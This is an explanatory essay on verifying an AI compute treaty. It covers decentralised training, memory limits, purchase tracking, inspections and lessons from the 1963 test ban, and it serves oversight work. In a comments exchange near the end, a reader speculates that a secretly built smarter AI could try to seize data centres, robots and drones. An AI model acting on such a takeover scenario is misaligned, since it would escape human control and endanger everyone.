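
In the usual training method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of a batch of data. The groups calculate how their copies should change, average those changes and apply the average to every copy before starting the next batch. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. One slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

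The changes take up about as much data as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if groups training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, exchanged them over household internet connections. At 32 bits per parameter and 60 million bits per second, sending the changes and receiving the average would take

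2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training would need about 235,000 of these exchanges, which would take more than 5,000 years. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that inside a data centre, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes a second.

Large companies can connect distant data centres with their own optical fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, connected by a 4,800-kilometre network that would add less than 1 per cent to construction costs. Each site would still draw hundreds of megawatts, so spreading training this way would overcome a power shortage but would not hide the sites. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough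 electricity, since several sites mean more permits, more complicated software and more connections that can fail.

### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method of low-communication training. Each group trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The groups then average how far their weights have moved:

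Average change = sum of (weights after H steps − starting weights) ÷ number of groups

They update the shared model using this average and some of the momentum from earlier updates, and every group continues training from the updated model. The groups could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

Later methods also made each exchange smaller, for example by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. Streaming DiLoCo, from early 2025, sends the model in pieces while training continues and needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Clark pointed out in *Import AI 398* that much AI policy relies on monitoring large data centres, an approach that such methods undermine.

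*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the newest version, in which the groups no longer wait for one another. A central program merges updates once enough groups have sent theirs. The Google team's main aim was to stop broken chips from interrupting training. In its simulation of 2.4 million chips, a single tightly linked system did useful work 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for 16 separate groups. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions in a test matched the quality of one trained in a single data centre. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to keep improving these methods, whether or not anyone wants to evade a treaty.

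### The largest public runs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training that one organisation coordinates across several sites from training on computers that a community contributes. Most public training runs over the internet are community projects led by start-ups. A secret government project would more likely have one owner and many sites, but it could use the same methods.

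The table shows how far the public projects have got. The compute figures for Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B come from the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 17 on average |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 3 copies of the model, each split among participants |
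| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 participants, each holding part of the model |

Covenant-72B used almost half the compute at which the MIRI draft's ban begins, and at least 70 participants took part over the course of the run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that the model scored 67.1 per cent on a common test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much the distributed method lowered the model's quality. An earlier community model with 40 billion parameters, Consilience, scored 24.2 per cent on the same test, about what guessing would achieve.

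Orion-100B is the largest model in the table but had the least training, using less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that the developers stopped training after about two days to save money, since they only wanted to show that the system worked.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest runs overall. The largest decentralised runs still used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks these projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, and the two later runs in the table used less than Covenant-72B.

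Epoch AI's doubts are about volunteers and start-ups, but a government could buy the chips or might already have them. If a treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, how close dispersed runs come to that limit matters more than how close they come to the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half the compute the limit allows. A dispersed run of 10^27 FLOP would be about 2,000 times larger than any run in the table.

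Refining a finished model may be easier to disperse, because much of the work is generating answers, which computers can do separately. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 contributing machines to refine an existing model with 32 billion parameters. In later tests the refined model seemed to do worse than the original, though Kryś and colleagues say the dispersed training may not have been the cause.

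*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study (Rahman, 2026), finds that low-communication training weakens rules based only on the size of each cluster.

### What is lost as groups multiply

Groups that train separately learn somewhat different things, and averaging their weights doesn't fully make up for it. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, N groups would need

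Compute needed = compute on one site × 1.5^(ln N ÷ ln 8)

for an equally good model. That is 2.25 times as much for 64 groups and about six times as much for 10,000. The larger figures are extrapolations. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with 16 groups or fewer and models of up to 16 billion parameters, as Rahman acknowledges.

The computers may also work more slowly. Covenant-72B's groups spent about 94.5 per cent of their time computing, so they lost little time to waiting. Pluralis-8B relied mostly on consumer graphics cards, whose owners came and went throughout the 40-day run. It processed 63 per cent as much text as a conventional cluster of H100s with the same rated computing power, according to Avraham and colleagues.

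### Why waste helps the monitor

Spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the computing it needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect controls on chips to remain useful. Suppose that a cheat loses a factor of 1.5 in quality and its chips do 63 per cent as much useful work. To train an equally good model in the same time, it needs

1.5 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 2.4 times as many chips

The figure is only illustrative, since the two losses come from different experiments. At that rate, a model that would take 16,000 H100s on one site would take about 38,000 across many small sites. In a world with 10 million H100s, inspectors could miss up to 0.38 per cent of them, instead of 0.16 per cent, before a cheat had enough. A model that would take 160 H100s on one site would take about 380, or 0.004 per cent of the total, and inspectors making a realistic count would still miss far more than that.

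A cheat that can't get more chips has to train for longer, which gives others more time to discover it. The cheat also needs people to find premises, install equipment and make repairs in many places. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of informing each year, as assumed earlier, expanding the team from 20 people to 100 would raise the yearly chance of exposure from 18 to 63 per cent.

More sites don't automatically make discovery more likely. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of finding each of 20 sites, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one is

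1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

But smaller sites are harder to see. If the chance of discovering each one fell to 0.25 per cent, the chance of finding at least one would be about the same as for a single site with a 5 per cent chance of discovery. Purchases and staff are therefore more likely than satellite images to reveal a dispersed project.

### Counting memory as well as speed

The MIRI draft counts chips that work together on a task as one cluster, so a government that secretly used many groups of chips to train one model would break the registration rule, however small each group was. The violation would be hard to prove, because an inspector who found one of the groups might see only a cluster small enough to be legal on its own.

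It helps to have a low limit on what anyone can keep unregistered in one place, and to measure it in more than one way. An American reporting rule from 2023 measured clusters by speed and counted only those with fast links. Rahman examined a version of the MIRI draft that also measured only speed, and recommended adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, as much as 16 H100s have. In the simplest kind of low-communication training, each group must hold the whole model, so its memory limits the model's size. At the 16 bytes per parameter used earlier, and leaving no room for intermediate results, the largest possible model has

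1,280 billion ÷ 16 = 80 billion parameters

The memory limit is a much greater obstacle to a run of 10^26 FLOP than to one of 10^24. An 80-billion-parameter model reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 2 trillion tokens, which is a reasonable amount of text for a model of that size. To reach 10^26 FLOP, it would need about 208 trillion tokens, six times as many as Meituan used for LongCat 2.0. It would have to train on much of the same text repeatedly, and would end up worse than a larger model trained with the same compute.

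Developers can also divide a model between sites, as they did with Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B, so large dispersed runs would still be possible under a memory limit. But Rahman estimates that a cheat would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The burden on everyone else would be small. An ordinary eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes, half the limit, and film studios' rendering computers mostly use another type of memory that wouldn't count.

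Limits on connections between sites look less promising. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that restrictions on networking are of "increasingly questionable" use now that training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Rahman also advises against capping internet speeds, which would burden the public, and expects little from monitoring internet traffic. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could instead focus more on memory and the networking equipment inside servers.

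A treaty with a memory limit would still need a chip register, and the register would have to include old chips. Newer training methods let fast and slow chips contribute to the same run, so a register of only recent chips would omit older ones that a cheat could use alongside them.

### Following purchases and protecting informants

Financial investigators already look for people who split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule, a practice called structuring. A treaty body could look for the same pattern in orders for chips, servers and electrical equipment. A company that places 20 small orders through different subsidiaries may have a good explanation, but an auditor could ask for it and check whether the equipment is where the company says it is.

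An article in Transformer quotes Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think fears about dispersed training are overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, so governments can watch what those companies buy. This argument is convincing for frontier models, but thousands of organisations could afford the chips for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. The article also argues that dispersed sites would need conspicuous new fibre-optic cables, but models have since been trained over ordinary internet connections, which makes this doubtful.

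Financial checks work best on private companies, since a government could order its own banks not to cooperate. Foreign suppliers' records would still be useful if the government had bought the equipment abroad.

Rewards for whistleblowers need no new hardware and could start immediately. A programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their tips and protects them from retaliation. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting breaches of the export controls on AI chips. Rahman proposes also rewarding people who report forbidden training.

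Protecting whistleblowers may matter more than paying them. Someone who maintains servers at one small site may not know what the servers are for, so they should be able to report a suspicion without proving it. An informant in a country whose government runs the secret project may have to flee before reporting it. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private cheats but not against states.

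### Inspecting more than one site

An inspector who finds one site of a dispersed project may be able to trace the rest through delivery notes, maintenance rotas, network records or the model's saved files. Shutting down that site alone might not stop the training, because systems like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue without some of their groups. The shutdown would also warn the operators of the other sites.

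Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. This would require more inspectors than a treaty might otherwise need, and the right to visit several places at short notice. Under their last nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year. Inspecting one dispersed AI project could use up such a quota in a day, so negotiators might have to let inspectors count visits to a group of linked sites as one inspection.

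Rahman rates registers, memory limits and inspections as only moderately effective against states, and expects them to work best alongside ordinary intelligence gathering. For example, if spies learned of one site, the register could show whether its chips were declared, and purchase records could help locate others.

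## Deciding how much doubt a treaty can accept

Registers, satellites, inspectors and spies can find more hidden chips together than any of them could alone, but no combination finds everything. A government that waited for certainty would never sign a treaty, so one that signs has to decide how much hidden computing it could live with, and for how long. Knowing the instruments' limits and false alarm rates can inform that decision, but politicians still have to decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification.

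### How detection builds up

The formula used earlier for informants also gives the chance of detection over time. If others have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret project each year, their chance of discovering it within five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, it is 83 per cent. Fairly weak detection can therefore be enough against a project that has to last a long time.

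It is much less useful against a short one. At the same yearly rates, a six-month training run has only a 5 or 16 per cent chance of being discovered. But the cheat also needs time to collect the chips and fit out a building. If the whole project takes two years, the chances rise to 19 and 51 per cent.

The formula overstates the chance of discovery when nobody knows how careful the cheat is. Suppose that half of all secret projects are careless, with a 19 per cent chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 1 per cent chance. The average in the first year is 10 per cent. For a project with a steady 10 per cent annual risk, the formula gives an 88 per cent chance of discovery over 20 years, but the true figure for this mixture is 58 per cent. Most careless projects are soon discovered, while most careful ones are still running after 20 years. Ten years without a discovery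 are therefore some evidence that nobody is cheating, but a careful project would probably also go undetected for that long.

### When one deception defeats several methods

If three detection methods each miss half of all hidden sites, and their failures are unrelated, a hidden site has only a 12.5 per cent chance (0.5^3) of escaping all three. *How to Catch a GPU* applies this reasoning to satellite images and electricity records. It treats them as independent because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still use an unusual amount of power.

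That is reasonable for a site nobody has disguised. But a state that puts its chips in a working factory can use the same cover story to explain the cooling units, the steady power use and the equipment purchases. Suppose this story has a 40 per cent chance of fooling all three methods at once. For each method still to miss half of all sites overall, it must miss one in six when the story fails. The chance that all three miss is then

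0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)^3 ≈ 40 per cent

So the three methods together catch 60 per cent of hidden sites instead of 87.5 per cent. A fourth method that could be fooled by the same cover story would add almost nothing. An informant inside the factory, with the same 50 per cent chance of success but no reason to believe the cover story, would raise the total to 80 per cent.

Harack and colleagues recommend combining tools that make up for each other's weaknesses. Having many tools doesn't guarantee this, because a government that controls the utility, the customs service and the police can falsify all three sets of records with one order.

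### The size at which enforcement fails

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three jobs: stopping the misuse of declared chips, keeping newly made chips inside the system, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each, it looks for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of compute below which a policy stops working.

It concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail long before the other two jobs. Inspectors can watch declared chips one by one, however low the limit is, and can cut the power as a last resort. New chips come from a handful of factories. But as hidden sites get smaller, they resemble a larger number of innocent buildings.

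The paper puts the threshold at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal the site. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many H100s could perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days.

The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about one-sixtieth of this amount. The proposed limits of 10^27 FLOP are about 16 times this amount, so they look enforceable. They look less enforceable if a state hides the site, because the paper then cannot rule out clusters of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size could pass 10^27 FLOP in under ten months.

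The figure of 10,000 is tentative, since it rests mostly on the single software test described earlier. The breaking point is also probably less sharp than the term suggests, since the chance of detection presumably changes gradually with size. The idea is still useful, because anyone who proposes a limit then has to say how large a violation they expect to find.

The paper also points out that if inspectors really do track every new chip, nobody can add to the hidden stock after the treaty begins. The search then gets easier in one respect, because old chips break. But better training methods make the survivors more useful. If a fifth of the hidden chips fail each year and methods improve by a factor of a, the amount of useful training they can do each year changes by a factor of

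0.8 × a

If methods improve 1.4-fold a year, the effective amount of hidden computing grows by 12 per cent a year, and if they improve threefold, it more than doubles. It shrinks only if methods improve less than 1.25-fold a year. Under a treaty that did not restrict research, an amount of hidden computing that was acceptable at the start could therefore be too much a few years later.

### How much time a small project would need

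Take a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s and an ability that needs 10^27 FLOP when the treaty begins. At 40 per cent utilisation the cluster performs about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP a year. It reaches the ability after t years, when

1.25 × 10^26 × t = 10^27 ÷ a^t

| Yearly improvement in methods | Time needed | Chance of discovery at 10% a year | Chance of discovery at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 57% | 94% |
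| 1.4-fold | 3 years | 27% | 65% |
| Threefold | 1.5 years | 15% | 42% |

The table assumes that the chips keep working, that the project learns of every improvement immediately, and that it can apply new methods to a partly trained model, all of which favour the cheat. The pace of research matters about as much as the quality of the intelligence services. Slowing the improvement in methods from threefold to 1.4-fold a year raises the chance of discovery from 15 to 27 per cent, even with no improvement in intelligence gathering.

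Plan A's authors are less worried about small projects, because they expect a shortage of chips to slow down research as well as training. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further work estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly produce better AI systems, would go six times more slowly. The 80 per cent range is 3.5 to 8 times. If the same rule holds for larger gaps, then

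Slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ of the compute ratio)

A secret project with a thirtieth of a leading company's computing power would be about 14 times slower. In Plan A's scenario, the pause comes roughly a year before the leading companies would otherwise have reached superintelligence, so the secret project would need about 14 years to get there. This fits Plan A's claim that it would take more than a decade.

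At the lower end of their range, though, the project would need only about six years. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of discovery, others would have a 47 per cent chance of catching it in time, compared with 77 per cent over 14 years. The authors attribute most of their uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now. Their estimate is also for superintelligence, and a government that only wanted a better tool for breaking into rivals' computers might get what it needed much sooner.

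### Letting open projects run ahead, or holding everyone still

Under Plan A, supervised projects would keep improving their models, so a secret project would have to overtake them to gain much. A treaty like the MIRI draft would hold everyone near the same level, so any secret progress would put the cheater ahead.

This difference led to an argument in the comments under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the post that announced Plan A. A reader asked why the two governments, if they were willing to go that far, wouldn't destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that make them. The reader thought rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years if the deal collapsed, long enough to negotiate another.

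A Plan A co-author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A. If everyone else had stopped, the same project might make its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient by 2040 and be a few years from automating AI research.

The reader answered that Plan A was the more vulnerable of the two, because it would fill the world with data centres, robots and drones, and whoever secretly built a smarter AI could try to take over some of them. In a world without them, the cheat would first have to build factories, which others would see and bomb. Without giving evidence for either estimate, the reader also put the chance that spies would uncover such a project at over 70 per cent and thought that most of its chips would fail within about five years.

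Each of them was probably right about a different danger. Under Plan A, a hidden project is less likely to get ahead, but one that did would have far more to work with. Dismantling chips has the opposite effects. The author said the team had a model of such situations and the answer wasn't obvious.

Tom Davidson makes a related criticism, that Plan A piles up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the rules collapsed. In response, the AI Futures Project accepts that a version of the plan could avoid this by limiting chips more and research less, and says such limits would be easier to enforce.

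The amount of hidden computing a treaty can tolerate therefore depends on what it allows in the open. Plan A might survive several hundred thousand missing chips for some years, while a treaty that froze everyone at 10^24 FLOP would have trouble with a few thousand. Neither could last for ever if methods kept improving. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

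### What inspectors would learn besides

More inspections would reduce the doubt, but inspectors also see things unrelated to the treaty. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* sets out the argument, from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, that this problem explains why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money. A deal has to be open enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but secret enough that neither learns how to beat the other in a war. Sometimes detecting cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow. Then no acceptable deal exists, even if both governments would have kept their word.

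Satellite monitoring mostly avoids the problem of exposing secrets to a rival, because the rival is taking the pictures anyway, but on-site inspections do not. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, which both sides knew and quietly accepted.

For AI, this means a low limit would expose many secrets as well as being hard to enforce. Inspectors could rely largely on satellites and sales records to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but to enforce one of 10^24 they would need access to almost any office, factory or army base with room for 20 servers.

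Inspections of large data centres would be sensitive too, because the same chips may serve shoppers and a spy agency on the same day. Daley says a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. He expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying hands over less data, its rival is left with more doubt, and the rival's politicians demand more access. Better software for analysing the data could speed this up, since it might extract secrets from records that looked harmless when the state released them.

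Engineers can sometimes limit what inspectors learn. Nuclear researchers have worked on equipment that confirms an object is a warhead without revealing its design. At a suspected AI site, inspectors would mainly need to find out whether the building contains more undeclared AI chips than the treaty allows. They could do this without reading anything stored on the machines, and the host could cover unrelated equipment. They would still learn where the building's entrances are and who works there. Daley thinks it is still conjecture that monitoring AI chips could reliably separate the evidence from the secrets when a hostile state is involved.

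### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree to ban all nuclear tests. Outsiders could detect explosions in the air or the sea, but seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to The Harvard Crimson, the American government believed that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

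The two sides spent years haggling over the number of visits. A chronology in Time records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets said they might accept two or three. In April the two Western governments suggested 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a press report from the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

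On 15 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections at all. The US State Department's *338. Editorial Note* quotes the telegram that the American negotiator sent home that day. He and his British colleague had said that they still preferred a complete ban, but would accept a ban on tests in the air, in space and in the sea, without inspections. The treaty the three countries signed that year left out underground tests.

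Daley argues that both three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many visits they needed. As a made-up example, suppose seismographs recorded 20 doubtful tremors a year and one was a secret test. Seven random visits would have a 35 per cent chance of including the test, and three would have a 15 per cent chance. If the Soviet Union carried out one such test a year for five years, the chance of visiting at least one would be 88 per cent with seven visits a year and 56 per cent with three. Seven is clearly better, but even three might have deterred a government afraid of being caught.

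The two sides disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty as well as the number of visits. Opponents of a ban could also point to technical doubts. A bomb that explodes in a large enough cavern sends out a weaker signal, and nobody knew quite how hard this would be to arrange. Opponents assumed that it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Opponents of a compute treaty could raise similar doubts by describing one more place to hide a few servers.

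Negotiators on AI could follow the 1963 test ban by prohibiting only the training runs that outsiders can see. A limit of 10^27 FLOP with few inspections would roughly do this. It would be less stable than the test ban because a run of 10^25 FLOP produces a better model as methods improve, whereas a five-kiloton explosion stays the same size.

Daley recommends that governments and companies test possible monitoring systems together before they start bargaining. An international group of scientists spent two decades on this kind of work for nuclear tests, and a later treaty used many of the group's ideas. The work on AI would have to go much faster. In one experiment, a country could hide several clusters of known sizes on its own territory and let a foreign team look for them. The results would be far better evidence than anyone has now about how large a cluster can be hidden.

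### Challenge inspections

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections. In these inspections, the monitoring body names a site, the host must let inspectors in within a fixed time, and the inspectors look for undeclared chips. This lets a state act on a tip without publishing it, although its choice of building may reveal something about the source.

That time has to be short, because one lorry could carry away the 20 servers needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that the inspectors begin with a 10 per cent suspicion of a building, and that a prompt visit has an 80 per cent chance of finding any chips that are there. If they find nothing, their suspicion should fall to

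(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 per cent

If the host delays inspectors for two weeks and their chance of finding the chips drops to 30 per cent, finding the building empty only lowers their suspicion to about 7 per cent.

A refusal to admit inspectors is harder to interpret, because an honest government may also have something in the building that it wants to keep secret. If a guilty host refuses 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 30 per cent, a refusal raises a 10 per cent suspicion to only 25 per cent, which is too little to justify sanctions. A treaty can make secrecy a weaker excuse by letting the host cover unrelated equipment and choose the inspectors' route, as long as they can check every place big enough for the chips. If innocent hosts then refuse only 5 per cent of the time, and guilty ones still refuse 90 per cent, a refusal raises the suspicion to 67 per cent.

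The treaty could also make it a violation to refuse access after the deadline. The other parties could then respond without first proving that the chips existed. Without such a rule, a cheating party could always refuse an inspection and dispute the evidence instead.

Many visits would end without a clear answer. Inspectors might find a room with heavy cabling, powerful cooling and no servers, or a dozen old servers that the owner says he forgot to register. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach, and on penalties ranging from closer inspection to loss of access to each other's markets. If the room was empty, inspectors could ask for the purchase records, interview the staff and come back unannounced. They could register the old servers and check where the owner's other equipment went.

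The parties also have to decide what happens to disputed chips while they argue. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a regime in which owners switch off declared hardware that monitors can't verify, and the monitors check that it stays off. Applying that rule to disputed hardware would cost the owner of a dozen forgotten servers very little, but it could cost the owner of a large commercial data centre millions of dollars a day. The parties would probably want stronger evidence before switching off the data centre.

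The treaty also needs to limit the number of challenge inspections, or a state could use them to look around its rival's military bases. A total covering several years, which the West reportedly offered in April 1963, might suit AI better than a yearly quota, because a state could save inspections in quiet years and use them later on a project spread over many sites.

All of this has to happen before the training ends. If spies need four months to notice a six-month run and diplomats need three more to arrange a visit, the inspectors will arrive a month after the model is finished. Daley says detection at that stage gives the other parties information but no warning. They could still seize the chips and punish the government responsible, but they would also have to decide whether to keep to the limit while their rival had a model they were not allowed to build.
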